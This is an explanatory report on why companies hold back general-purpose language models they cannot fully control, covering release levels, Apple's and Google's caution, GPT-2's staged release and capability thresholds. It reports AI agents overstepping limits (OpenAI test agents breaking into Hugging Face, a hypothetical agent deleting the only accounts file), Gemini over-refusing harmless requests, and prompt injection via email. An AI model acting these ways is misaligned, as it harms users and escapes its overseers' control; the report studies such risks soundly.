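# Why some firms hold back technology they cannot control: the case of general-purpose language models

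## What it means to control a technology after release

Some firms release a product only once they can control it, which means predicting what it will do, keeping it within bounds and fixing it when it goes wrong. Apple's executives reportedly rejected proposals to let the voice assistant Siri hold extended conversations because they considered the feature gimmicky and "difficult to control", according to MacRumors' *Report Details Turmoil Behind Apple's AI Efforts* (2023), a summary of an investigation by The Information. The company preferred to have about 20 writers compose Siri's answers in advance.

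The rule is hard to apply to general-purpose language models, which are software that learns from a broad range of text and can then attempt many tasks its developer did not choose in advance. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models. To judge whether a firm lacked control over one, it helps to know which powers count as control and who holds them.

### Five abilities and their holders

Controllability is how far someone can predict, limit, observe, correct and withdraw a technology. For a language model, that person or body may be the developer who trained it, a business customer who builds a product on it, a user, or the state.

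Predicting means knowing before release what the technology will do when other people use it. The developer is best placed to do this, since outsiders can test an unreleased model only with its permission, but even the developer cannot predict this well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that results in tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in practice. A business customer knows less about the model but more about the setting where it will be used, so *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) lists testing by customers among the ways to manage risk.

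Limiting a model means making some outputs or uses impossible, or at least harder. The usual methods are safeguards: trained refusals, filters, monitoring and limits on access. A developer can build these in and require its business customers to keep to a narrow range of uses, which those customers can narrow further. Users decide what to ask and which permissions to grant, and a state can ban a use and punish anyone who continues it.

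How much anyone can observe of a model's use depends largely on who runs the computers. A developer that hosts its own model can log the inputs and outputs, while a business customer sees only its own product's traffic and a user sees only their own conversation. Governments mostly rely on what others report to them. For example, the companies that signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI have promised to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.

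Correction means changing a product that people already use. A developer can retrain a hosted model or add a filter, and every user gets the new version at once. Business customers can also rewrite the instructions they give the model, while users can only rephrase their requests.

The last resort is to withdraw the technology. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) records that Meta took down the public demo of Galactica, a language model, within three days after people pointed out risks such as disinformation. A customer can also withdraw its own product. A state can order a company to switch off a service, but it cannot reach every private copy of a model that people have already downloaded.

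A firm may be able to withdraw a technology without being able to predict how people will respond to it. Meta, for example, could withdraw its Galactica demo even though it had apparently not foreseen the reception. A firm that is content with being able to withdraw a technology will therefore release much that a firm insisting on prediction would hold back, and both may sincerely describe themselves as careful about control.

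### The narrower sense in car safety

Car engineers already have a technical definition of controllability, from ISO 26262, the international safety standard for electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System* (Becker, Yount and colleagues, 2018), a study for the US road-safety agency, quotes it as the ability to avoid a specified harm through the "timely reactions of the persons involved", possibly with outside help. Those persons are the driver, the passengers and anyone near the vehicle, but not the manufacturer.

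The rating helps determine the standard's safety requirements, which get stricter as people become less able to control a hazard. Engineers grade each hazard by how badly it could hurt people, how often the situation arises, and how well the people present could avert the harm. The last of these grades runs from C0 ("controllable in general") to C3 ("difficult to control or uncontrollable"). A lookup table converts the three grades into a safety level from A (least demanding) to D (most demanding). For a hazard of the highest severity in a very common situation, the level is B if the people involved can easily control it, C if they can normally do so, and D if they can barely do so or not at all.

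Becker and colleagues applied this to a system that keeps a car in its lane by steering. They assigned level D to the case where the system steers too little at 100 to 130 kilometres an hour on a divided highway while the driver is not paying attention. They found no clear guidance for highly automated cars, some of which may have no steering wheel or pedals, so they assumed C3 throughout for the top two levels of automation.

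This definition of control is too narrow for language models in two ways. First, the vocabulary part of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018) covers only hazards from malfunctioning electronics. Becker and colleagues allow for an inattentive driver, but not for one who deliberately drives a working car into a crowd. Second, the definition considers only control at the scene, in the seconds before a crash. The target of a fraudulent email may spot the fraud but cannot stop the model from writing thousands more. If anyone can, it is the company that runs the model.

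### How a language model produces text, and what steers it

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary: how likely is this one to come next? The surrounding software picks a token, usually with an element of chance, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. In shorthand, each step draws from

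p(next token | tokens so far; weights)

where the weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that fix how the calculation goes. An essay, a computer program and an answer about blood pressure all come out of this one loop.

Training, rather than a programmer, sets a language model's weights. The model predicts tokens in existing text, and after each batch of predictions an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the correct tokens slightly more probable. For a leading model, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, good at continuing text, which the developer then trains further to act as an assistant. Engineers cannot remove an unwanted behaviour by finding and deleting the lines of code responsible, as they can in an ordinary program, because a language model has no such lines. Researchers also still understand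 its inner workings poorly.

People can steer a model, which means changing what it does through instructions, further training, or the tools and data it works with. The shorthand above shows where each of these takes effect.

Instructions work by changing the "tokens so far". The developer may put standing instructions at the start of the text, and the business customer may add its own before the user's request. Any web page or document the model reads is added to the same text, so a stranger who wrote the page can also influence the model's output.

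Further training changes a model's weights. A hospital supplier might train a general model on many radiological images, or a developer might reward answers that human raters prefer and penalise those they dislike. This can take few resources. Some researchers have produced highly capable models by further training on as few as 1,000 examples written by a stronger model, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

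Tools change what a language model's output can do without changing the probabilities the model assigns to tokens. If the surrounding software treats some of the output as commands, the model can search the web, edit files or make purchases. Developers call this combination an agent. The same weights may therefore carry little risk in a chat window but much more when connected to a company's payment system, and someone other than the developer can make that connection.

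Becker and colleagues could list the functions of a lane-keeping system, and counted 24. For six control actions, such as a command to shift the car sideways, they asked what would happen if the action came too early, too late, too strongly, too weakly or not at all. They identified 48 unsafe actions and traced them to a handful of hazards for the vehicle as a whole. The analysis took a lot of work, but it could be completed because the system's designers had decided what the system was for.

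Nobody can list all the functions of a general-purpose language model, because they depend on what people think to ask. Larger models also sometimes have abilities that smaller models trained in much the same way lack. Gipiškis and colleagues give the example of a model that gives surprisingly convincing medical advice, although no one developed it for that purpose or checked the advice for accuracy. They recommend monitoring models after release through published work, online forums and the model's own traffic. Because this monitoring partly replaces prediction, a developer that cannot observe its model loses more than a carmaker that cannot observe its cars. How tightly anyone can constrain such a model remains in dispute.

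### Misuse risk and behaviour risk

Misuse risk is the risk that a person uses the model to do harm. For example, a fraudster might have a model write messages in the name of a bank, and the model would be working as designed.

Behaviour risk is the risk that the model does something harmful or unauthorised that nobody asked for. Suppose an office manager tells an agent to tidy a shared drive, and the agent deletes the only copy of the accounts. The request was reasonable, and nobody meant any harm.

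The distinction changes who ought to hold the control. A fraudster is the source of the danger, so protection depends on whether the developer or the business customer can limit and observe what the fraudster does. The office manager wants the accounts safe as much as the developer does, and is well placed to be given the power to stop the agent. But agents act on their own, which leaves people less time to step in before the damage, so whoever sets up the agent may prefer to confine it in advance, for instance by denying it permission to delete files.

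Partial control over misuse can also be useful. Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019), in *Reducing Malicious Use of Synthetic Media Research*, break the path to harm into stages in which malicious people must learn that a capability exists, turn it into something they can use, and find it worthwhile to continue. Their example is Face2Face, a technique for altering a person's expressions in live video. Nobody had turned it into an easy-to-use product in the three years it had existed, and they judged that this made harmful use vastly less likely. By the same reasoning, a developer that withholds only the convenient version of a technology still limits misuse somewhat, but only until somebody else builds that version.

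### What the developer keeps at each level of release

Release is usually a matter of degree. Solaiman identified six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open, based on generative systems that developers had made public between 2018 and 2022. Solaiman does not score the levels by the five abilities, but most of the entries below follow from Solaiman's descriptions of what a developer can still track, revoke or enforce. The examples reflect how each system was first released.

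| Level of release | Predict | Limit | Observe | Correct | Withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fully closed:** nobody outside has access (DeepMind's Gopher) | From in-house tests only | Yes | Yes, staff use | Yes | Yes |
| **Staged:** release in steps, with a review between them (OpenAI's GPT-2) | Better with each step | Yes, for steps still to come | Partly, depending on the form of access | Yes, before the next step | Future steps only, if weights are already public |
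| **Hosted:** people use the model through the developer's own interface (Midjourney) | Partly; wide use brings surprises | Yes, closely | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **API:** customers' software sends requests to the developer's computers (GPT-3) | Partly; customers invent uses | Yes, through filters and caps on requests | Requests and replies, but not what follows from them | Yes | Yes, for one customer or all |
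| **Downloadable:** outsiders hold the weights (Meta's OPT-175B) | Before release only; others can alter the model | Weakly, through licences and vetting | Hardly | New versions only; old copies remain | No |
| **Fully open:** weights, training data and code are all public (BLOOM) | As above, with more outside study | Licence terms only | Hardly | New versions only; old copies remain | No |

A developer's control drops most sharply between API access and download. With API access or anything more restrictive, the model stays on computers the developer runs or rents, so the developer can change it or switch it off. Open weights are trained parameters that anyone can download, run and alter. Users can remove filters, and nobody can recall the copies. Ovadya and Whittlestone call the general pattern an "access ratchet", because wider access usually cannot be undone. A developer unsure about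 releasing a hosted model's weights can wait and publish them later.

The levels in the table are less strictly ordered than they appear, because some can be combined. Staged release sets the timing, and each stage still needs some form of access. OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, smallest first, while it and outside partners studied the possible harms. Restricted access, meaning release only to approved users on terms the developer can enforce, can be combined with hosting or an API. Solaiman finds it unreliable with downloads, because approved users can pass the files on. A large model's size still gives some protection, since ordinary consumer hardware is unlikely to run it.

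A developer can also lose control of a model without choosing to release it. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service and planned to publish the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days. Even if the weights stay private, outsiders can collect a closed model's answers through its API and train a smaller model to imitate them, a method known as distillation. The smaller model keeps working even if the developer shuts the original down.

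A company that gives outsiders no access to its model keeps full power to limit its use and withdraw it, but is less able to predict the model's behavior. It learns only from its own staff's tests, and outsiders with different backgrounds and languages never get the chance to find what those tests missed. Solaiman adds that closed release concentrates power in the few companies able to build such systems.

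When a developer releases a model for anyone to download, much of the control it gives up passes to whoever runs a copy, and a fraudster gets the same control as a legitimate business. A business can, for example, monitor its own users, retrain the model to suit them and keep a version it trusts for as long as it likes, whatever the developer later decides.

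## Holding back to protect an established business

A company that runs a model on its own computers can correct it or switch it off after a bad answer, but it cannot remove screenshots that people have already shared. If the company already sells products that people trust, one widely publicized bad answer may cost it more than a new chatbot would earn. It therefore has a commercial reason to wait until it can predict and limit what the chatbot will produce.

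### Why a trusted company has more to lose

People tend to judge a company's products together because they share a name. Gizmodo's *Why Google Isn't Rushing Forward With AI Chatbots* (December 2022) describes this risk for Google's search engine. If Google released a chatbot that spread hateful misinformation, people might also lose confidence in its search results, whereas a start-up with no other product has nothing comparable to lose.

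A mistake can also do more harm when it comes from a company people trust. Someone who has looked up facts on Google for 20 years may accept an answer from Google's chatbot without checking it, even though they would doubt the same answer from an unfamiliar start-up. So the company's caution can protect its customers as well as its shareholders.

A large company also runs a greater risk of scandal than a start-up with the same model. Suppose one answer in a million is outrageous. A start-up whose users ask a million questions a day can expect one such answer daily, while a company whose users ask a billion can expect 1,000. A single outrageous answer is enough for a news story. Nobody can read every answer before users see it, so the company has to rely on tests and safeguards that will miss some of the outrageous ones.

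A company that waits can learn from the mistakes of those that release chatbots first. In 2016, Microsoft put a chatbot called Tay on Twitter to learn from its conversations with users, and within 24 hours it was posting racist messages and sympathy for Hitler. If the company that waits has hundreds of millions of customers, it can later add a better chatbot to products they already use. A start-up starts without customers, so it can rarely wait as long.

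### Apple, from scripted answers to Siri AI

Most of what outsiders know about Apple's early reasons comes from people who spoke anonymously. The Information interviewed more than three dozen former employees for its 2023 investigation, which is the source for the rejected conversations and the 20 or so writers. According to MacRumors, they also said that chief executive Tim Cook and other senior executives had asked for changes to Siri to prevent embarrassing responses. 9to5Mac quotes the investigation's conclusion that Apple's leaders had not "shown much stomach" for the "headline-grabbing gaffes" of ChatGPT and similar services.

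The former employees described a dispute in 2019 over a feature that answered questions with material from the web. Siri's designers demanded near-perfect accuracy before release, and the engineers spent months persuading them that a person didn't have to check every answer. The designers also repeatedly rejected a button for reporting bad answers, because they wanted Siri to seem "all-knowing". Until they eventually agreed to one, the engineers had trouble learning what Siri got wrong. To protect Siri's image, Apple had tightly limited its answers while weakening its own ability to observe and correct them.

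Some employees reportedly left because they found Apple too slow or too conservative, which may bias their accounts. They also described internal disorder, which may have held Siri back as much as caution did.

Apple's public actions fit their story, however. In June 2024 the company announced Apple Intelligence, a set of features that use its own language models. The technology analyst Evans observed in *Apple intelligence and AI maximalism* that none of these features was an open-ended chatbot. Users could press a button to summarise an email, but they could not ask Apple's model any question they liked. Apple offered to pass open-ended questions to ChatGPT instead. Google's Gemini had become notorious for suggesting that people put glue on pizza, and under Apple's arrangement any such advice would embarrass OpenAI rather than Apple. Evans was inferring Apple's motive from the design, but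 the design did shift this risk.

Even Apple's narrow features made embarrassing mistakes. In December 2024 the BBC complained that Apple's notification summaries had turned a BBC headline into a false claim that Luigi Mangione, a murder suspect, had shot himself. By January 2025 Apple was planning to switch off its news summaries, according to the blog of Willison (2026), a software developer. Apple had chosen the task in advance and users could not steer the model, but Apple still could not predict the output well enough.

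Apple had also promised a more personal Siri, which would search a user's messages and apps to answer questions such as when their mother's flight would land. In March 2025 it postponed these features, telling journalists only that the work would "take us longer than we thought". Bloomberg obtained a fuller explanation, leaked from an internal meeting. According to Willison's account, a Siri executive named Walker told staff that the features worked properly only two-thirds to 80% of the time, and that competitors might have launched them "in this state or worse".

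Willison also had a "hunch" that there was a security problem. If Siri read a user's email, a stranger could email it instructions to pass on private data, an attack called prompt injection. The failure rate in ordinary use is a poor measure of this danger, because an attacker will look for the cases that fail.

Apple reportedly had a stronger chatbot that it had not released. AppleInsider's *Siri Chatbot prototype nears ChatGPT quality, but hallucinates more than Apple wants* summarises a 2025 Bloomberg report that Apple was testing a model with 150 billion parameters that approached ChatGPT in quality. Apple held it back partly because the model invented too many answers, and senior executives disagreed about when to release it. This account is second-hand and names no sources, but it agrees with Walker's leaked remarks that Apple was waiting for something more reliable.

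Apple's executives later gave a different reason. In June 2026 Mike Rockwell, who had taken over the Siri team the year before, told journalists that Apple had built a working version on top of the old Siri in 2025 and then abandoned it. According to TechRadar's *‘We tore it to the ground’* (2026), Rockwell said the team had not felt that it was "really delivering on the vision and the experience" they wanted. This reason concerns ambition more than control, since even a perfectly predictable assistant could fall short of that vision. Both explanations may be true, since an executive presenting a new product has little reason to dwell on how often the old one failed.

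The rebuilt assistant, called Siri AI, sends some requests to a custom 1.2-trillion-parameter version of Google's Gemini, according to The Next Web's *Apple finally ships its AI do-over* (2026). When Apple announced Siri AI in June 2026, software chief Craig Federighi complained that some companies were "racing forward, seemingly pursuing AI for the sake of AI" (Fortune, 2026). He also told Tom's Guide (2026) and other outlets that Apple did not see Siri as "a separate chatbot", although it now has its own app and can hold a conversation.

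Apple (2026) began releasing Siri AI on September 14 as an English-only beta. Users first had to join a waitlist (AppleInsider, *How to join the Siri AI waitlist in iOS 27*, 2026). Holt (2026), in *Siri AI is here as Apple releases iOS 27, macOS Golden Gate*, noted that Apple had not yet resolved problems for users in the EU and China. Apple (2026) added more languages on October 26. Siri AI offers the kind of conversation Apple's executives had reportedly rejected, but Apple released it in steps that let it limit how many people used it at first.

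### Google, from LaMDA to Gemini

Google kept a chatbot mostly in-house for years, then launched one in a hurry. Daniel De Freitas, who joined Google in 2016, started the chatbot as a side project and recruited colleagues who neglected their regular jobs to help, according to Business Insider's *A former Google researcher behind a seminal AI paper*. Google demonstrated it publicly in 2020 as Meena and later renamed it LaMDA. In August 2022 Google let outsiders try LaMDA, but only through an app called AI Test Kitchen, which limited conversations to structured scenarios.

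Google's reasons are better documented than Apple's, because several people gave them under their own names. At a staff meeting in December 2022, shortly after OpenAI released ChatGPT, employees asked whether LaMDA had been a "missed opportunity". Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI division, replied that Google faced much more "reputational risk" and was moving "more conservatively than a small startup". CNBC reported the remarks, and Slashdot's *Google Execs Warn Company's Reputation Could Suffer If It Moves Too Fast* excerpts that report at length. Because Dean was speaking to staff, his remarks are less likely than a press release to be mere publicity, although executives answering worried employees also have reason to make a delay sound deliberate.

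Dean said the chatbot format "really strikes a need that people seem to have", according to 9to5Google (2022), but he thought the technology was not ready for a broad launch. Factual errors mattered especially in anything like search, and in other uses Google had to worry about biased, toxic or unsafe output. OpenAI released ChatGPT despite similar defects. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said a mistake would hurt Google more because people have to trust the answers they get from it.

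Noam Shazeer gave much the same explanation after leaving Google. Shazeer was a lead author of the Google paper on the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, and founded a chatbot start-up, Character.AI, with De Freitas. Asked on a podcast in 2023 why Google had not released a chatbot sooner, Shazeer said that large companies had concerns about "launching projects that can say anything" and weighed "how much you're risking versus how much you have to gain". Shazeer was criticising Google's caution and, as the founder of a rival, had an interest in making the company look timid, but Dean gave the same motive while defending that caution.

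In April 2026 Pichai put more weight on quality. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, he said on another podcast that Google had already conceived the product that became ChatGPT, but that the internal version of LaMDA was "a lot more toxic" and Google had "a higher bar, maybe" for what it would release. Free Press Journal's *Google Created ChatGPT-Like Tech First But Held Back, Says Sundar Pichai* (2026) adds that Pichai said LaMDA had not had enough training on feedback from human raters. This explanation is more flattering than fear of embarrassment, and Pichai gave it more than three years later. But it does not contradict the earlier account, since Dean had already mentioned toxic output in 2022.

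ChatGPT's success made Google move faster. Pichai reportedly reorganised teams under a "code red", and in February 2023 Google published a video of its own chatbot, Bard, which the public could not yet use. In the video, Bard made a factual error about the James Webb Space Telescope, and shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet, fell sharply, as Mollman (2023) reported in *Google’s head of ChatGPT rival Bard reassures employees*. That one error, which Google's staff could have checked for, seems to have been enough to alarm investors. They were also worried about Microsoft, which launched a version of its Bing search engine with ChatGPT's technology the same month, so the fall cannot be attributed to the error alone.

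Google then tried to lower expectations by describing Bard as something other than a search engine. At a staff meeting in March, an employee asked why Google would apply a factually unreliable model to search, where facts matter most. Jack Krawczyk, who led work on Bard, replied that Bard was "not search" but a creative companion, though he conceded, "We can’t stop users from trying to use it like search." People used to asking Google for facts would ask Bard for them too, however Google advertised it.

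Google had another public failure in February 2024, after it renamed Bard as Gemini. It paused Gemini's ability to generate images of people because users had obtained historically absurd pictures, including people of colour in Nazi-era German uniforms. Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice-president at Google, wrote on the company's blog that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people but had not allowed for requests where a range was plainly wrong. The model had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests. The failure thus resulted from a measure meant to prevent embarrassment. Google could withdraw the feature at once because it hosted the model, and it began to restore the feature that August.

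### A worked example

An invented example shows how the size of a company can decide whether it releases a model, even when its control over the model is the same as everyone else's. Suppose that releasing a chatbot would gain a company $1 billion, and that a scandal over the chatbot's answers would cost 2% of the company's value. A company worth $1,000 billion would lose $20 billion in a scandal. If p is the chance of one, the expected result of release, in billions of dollars, is

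1 − 20p

This is positive only if p is below 5%. A company worth $20 billion would lose just $0.4 billion in a scandal, so it would always release, because it would come out $0.6 billion ahead even if a scandal were certain.

Now suppose both companies have the same model, with the same control over it and a 10% chance of scandal. The small company releases it, and the large one waits because it has more business to lose. Both weigh the possible gains and losses in the same way, so waiting does not show that the large company has higher standards.

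Then a rival launches a chatbot, and waiting starts to cost the large company $3 billion in lost business. It now compares 1 − 20p with −3, so release is better whenever p is below 20%. The chance is still 10%, so the company releases the model it had been holding back, even though it is no better able to predict, limit or correct the model than before.

| Company | Gain from release | Loss in a scandal | Cost of waiting | Releases if the chance of scandal is |
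|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worth $20bn | $1bn | $0.4bn | None | Anything up to 100% |
| Worth $1,000bn, no rival | $1bn | $20bn | None | Below 5% |
| Worth $1,000bn, after a rival's launch | $1bn | $20bn | $3bn | Below 20% |

Google's change of course looks like a move from the second row to the third. In December 2022 Dean told staff that the technology was not ready for a broad launch, and about two months later Google was promoting Bard. Google may have improved its model in the meantime, but the error in the video suggests that the model still got facts wrong. Apple's case is harder to place because, in the three years between the report of the rejected conversations and the launch of Siri AI, the available models got much better and pressure from rivals grew.

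The result depends heavily on the invented numbers. If a scandal cost only 0.5% of the company's value, the large company's limit would be 20% from the start. The 2% figure is plausible, since Apple's share price fell by nearly that much after it announced Siri AI, according to Michigan Public (2026). But that fall followed a product launch without any scandal, so a single day's price change is weak evidence of lasting damage. A rival's launch may also make scandals less damaging, because people who have seen several chatbots invent facts pay less attention when another one does.

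A more serious weakness is the assumption that both companies gain the same $1 billion. A company with a billion customers could earn far more from a chatbot than a start-up could. If the gain were 0.1% of each company's value, the small company would gain only $0.02 billion while risking $0.4 billion, so its limit would also be 5%. Size makes a company cautious only if it has more to lose without proportionately more to gain. Apple's executives apparently thought this was true of extended conversations with Siri, which they considered gimmicky. Google's executives could see more to gain, though a chatbot might also have reduced the company's advertising revenue from search.

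A company that holds back a chatbot to protect its established business is considering only the harm to itself. If the chatbot helps a fraudster and nobody traces the fraud back to it, the company loses nothing, apart from any legal liability, while a ridiculous recipe that hurts nobody could do the company serious damage. The company will therefore control embarrassing answers more carefully than harmful ones that are unlikely to make the news.

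### When waiting damages the brand

Waiting can harm a company's reputation too. Apple gave no date for the new Siri at its developer conference in June 2025. Dipanjan Chatterjee, an analyst at Forrester Research, called the silence "deafening" and warned that time was running out (Fortune, 2025). A year later, Michigan Public reported that repeated delays had raised questions about Apple's commitment to AI.

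In the worked example, this damage has the same effect as losing business to a rival. Each extra $1 billion that waiting costs the large company raises its limit for the risk of a scandal by five percentage points. If waiting costs $19 billion, the company should release the chatbot even if a scandal is certain. So a company that cares about its reputation may have good reason to launch something it controls poorly. It needs to compare the damage from launching with the damage from waiting.

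But much of the damage to Apple came from promising the features too early. It advertised the personal Siri in 2024, then took down the video of one advertisement when it announced the delay. Axios' *Delays cast a cloud over Apple Intelligence* quotes John Gruber, a specialist Apple writer who was not much bothered by the lateness itself: "The fiasco is that Apple pitched a story that wasn't true." Apple had been known for promoting products only when they were ready to ship, so the early promise damaged the trust that caution was meant to protect. If it had said nothing until the features worked, it would still have faced complaints about falling behind, but not about breaking a promise.

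Holding back technology does not help a company keep its engineers. Three people who had worked on Siri's search features left Apple for Google because they thought it was a better place to work on language models, even though Cook tried to persuade them to stay. Google also lost Shazeer and De Freitas, the engineer who had started its chatbot, to a company where they could release one.

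## Holding back to prevent serious harm

Some AI developers say they hold models back because a model could help someone do serious damage, or do it unprompted, and their safeguards are not yet good enough to prevent this. Unlike concern for reputation, this reason applies even to harm that nobody would trace back to the company. On this view, the more capable a model is, the stronger its safeguards need to be. A model that can break into a bank's computers, for example, should stay unreleased until its developer can stop both the users and the model from misusing that skill.

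The argument for holding back is that releasing a model too soon may cause permanent harm, while waiting too long leaves people without a useful product for some months. Nobody can recall stolen medical records or a virus that has spread. But a delay makes nobody safer unless someone uses the time to build safeguards or repair what the model could attack.

### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019. The model could write coherent paragraphs, and OpenAI feared that people would misuse it to produce fake news, impersonate others in emails or automate abuse on social media.

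*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) is OpenAI's own account of what followed. Larger versions of a model tend to write more reliably, so OpenAI at first published only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters. It released the 355-million-parameter version in May, the 774-million version in August and the full 1.5-billion version in November.

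OpenAI used the nine months to look for signs of harm. It gave four research partners access to the larger versions, either under a legal agreement or through a secure interface. One partner, Cornell University, studied how easily machine-written disinformation deceives people, and another, a centre at the Middlebury Institute, studied how extremists might use the model. OpenAI's staff also monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate campaigns.

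OpenAI found some people discussing misuse of GPT-2 but no visible misuse, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. The participants showed little technical understanding. OpenAI believed that press coverage of GPT-2 had prompted their interest, so its public warning, which some critics saw as a bid for publicity, may have created some of the interest it later monitored.

This evidence is most informative about amateurs, because they are the ones who make plans on public forums. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that a government or a sophisticated criminal group could be misusing the model out of sight, and they knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and similar models. The lack of visible misuse could mean that OpenAI had exaggerated the danger, that the delay had worked, or that the misuse was well hidden, and we cannot tell which from nine months of watching forums.

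Meanwhile, outsiders built their own versions. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, replicated GPT-2 and planned to publish the result, but decided against it after talking to researchers. A group at Brown University published a similar model, partly to show that it was possible. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that secrecy was no longer workable, since motivated people could reproduce the model whatever OpenAI did. The delay had given people some time to prepare, but OpenAI could not have extended it indefinitely.

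OpenAI decided whether to release each version of GPT-2 one at a time, using what it had learned from the smaller ones. An outsider could not have known in February what findings would lead OpenAI to release the largest version or to stop. Several developers have since tried to write down such conditions in advance.

### How a capability threshold works

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer's policy requires stronger safeguards. The developer sets the threshold before it has a model that can reach it, which makes the standard harder to relax later, when an expensive model is ready and customers are waiting.

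OpenAI first published its thresholds in December 2023. The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), deals only with severe harm, which it defines as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It tracks three areas of ability and sets two thresholds in each, called High and Critical. In simplified form, they are:

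| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| **Biology and chemistry** | The model gives people with basic training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat | The model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can make a biological threat from start to finish without human help |
| **Cybersecurity** | The model automates whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws | The model finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal |
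| **AI self-improvement** | The model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | The model can fully automate AI research, for instance by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

Broadly, a model is rated High if it makes an existing danger much worse. Before releasing such a model, OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and it must protect the model against theft while developing it. The Critical level is for unprecedented dangers, and it requires safeguards during development too, even if OpenAI never plans to release the model. The 2025 text adds that OpenAI will halt further development until it has specified what safeguards would be good enough for the Critical level.

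The framework has separate cybersecurity safeguards for the two kinds of risk. To limit misuse risk, OpenAI must have protections against malicious users before it releases a High model to the public. To limit behaviour risk, it must have protections against the model itself before large numbers of its staff use it. An unreleased model cannot help a criminal unless someone steals it, but it can still do damage on the company's computers.

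OpenAI staff test what a model can do, and a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the process. All of these people work for OpenAI or sit on its board, so the company is judging the safety of a model it wants to sell.

They must also decide how many systems count as "many" and how well protected those systems must be. Judging whether the remaining risk is small enough is harder still. A written threshold makes it easier for outsiders to ask why OpenAI released a model, but the decision still requires judgement.

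### Anthropic keeps back Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that it would not offer to the general public because of the risk of misuse. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on the model's tests, Mythos Preview could find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities in major operating systems and web browsers without human direction. A zero-day vulnerability is a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about, so no fix exists when an attacker first uses it.

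The same skill can help a company repair its software. Anthropic therefore gave the model to a small number of organisations that maintain important software, on the condition that they use it only for cybersecurity work. Besides giving Anthropic more time, the delay let these organisations look for flaws and fix them before attackers had a model of similar ability.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules for catastrophic risks, did not require it to hold the model back. Anthropic wrote in a footnote to the system card that the decision "does not stem from" the policy. Under the policy, it assessed the risks from known and new chemical and biological weapons, from misaligned models (those that act against their developer's intentions) and from automated research. It concluded that catastrophic risk remained low. Cyberattacks were not among these risks, although they were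 the main reason for keeping the model back.

Anthropic was therefore stricter than its own rules required, which is evidence of its sincerity. It also means the rules failed to cover the ability that worried the company most. Because the rules had not required the restriction, they also did not specify when Anthropic could lift it.

The risk from the model's own behaviour played a smaller part. Anthropic described Mythos Preview as its best-aligned model by nearly every measure, but warned that its rare failures mattered more because it was so capable. For the first time, the company spent 24 hours reviewing a model's alignment before allowing widespread internal use, to make sure the model would not damage its systems. That use began on February 24. But Anthropic later found problems in its safety processes, including oversights that had put it at risk of underestimating what the model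 could do.

Anthropic also admitted that its tests were becoming less useful. Mythos Preview scored so highly on many of the objective tests that they could no longer measure the limits of its abilities, so the company relied more on trends and on the opinions of its staff. Deciding whether the model had crossed a capability threshold therefore depended partly on judgement.

By November, Anthropic was offering one underlying model under two names. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* describes Fable as the generally available version, with strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. This arrangement addresses the problem that had kept an earlier model, Mythos Preview, from the public.

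The two versions handle misuse differently. Suppose someone asks for a program that exploits a flaw in a web server. An attacker and the server's owner could send the same request, and a safeguard based only on the wording must either refuse both or help both. Fable's safeguards will therefore sometimes block the owner. Restricted access lets Anthropic consider who is making the request and give the owner help it would not give a stranger. This approach depends on Anthropic choosing its customers well and on those customers keeping their accounts secure.

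### OpenAI delays GPT-6 Astra

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company tightened its rules for training and testing in response. The company temporarily stopped its most advanced models from running code on its research computers or using tools that could reach the internet, then checked each kind of work before allowing it to resume. It also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful attempts at a task, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release.

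These measures applied to models that the public could not yet use. Withholding a model from customers does not stop it from misbehaving in a test, so OpenAI also had to hold back some of its own research.

A second problem followed within weeks. Astra, a model OpenAI was developing, did so well in tests that the company announced on August 7 that it could not rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI's previous models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had reached only High. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) promised to pause any work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that development would slow until the right safeguards were in place, as the framework required.

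The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt, not just slow, development of a Critical model until the company had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI stopped some of the work and continued the rest under new controls. This may have satisfied the rule if the new controls counted as the missing specification and if a model that might be Critical did not yet have to meet the full standard, both of which were for OpenAI to judge.

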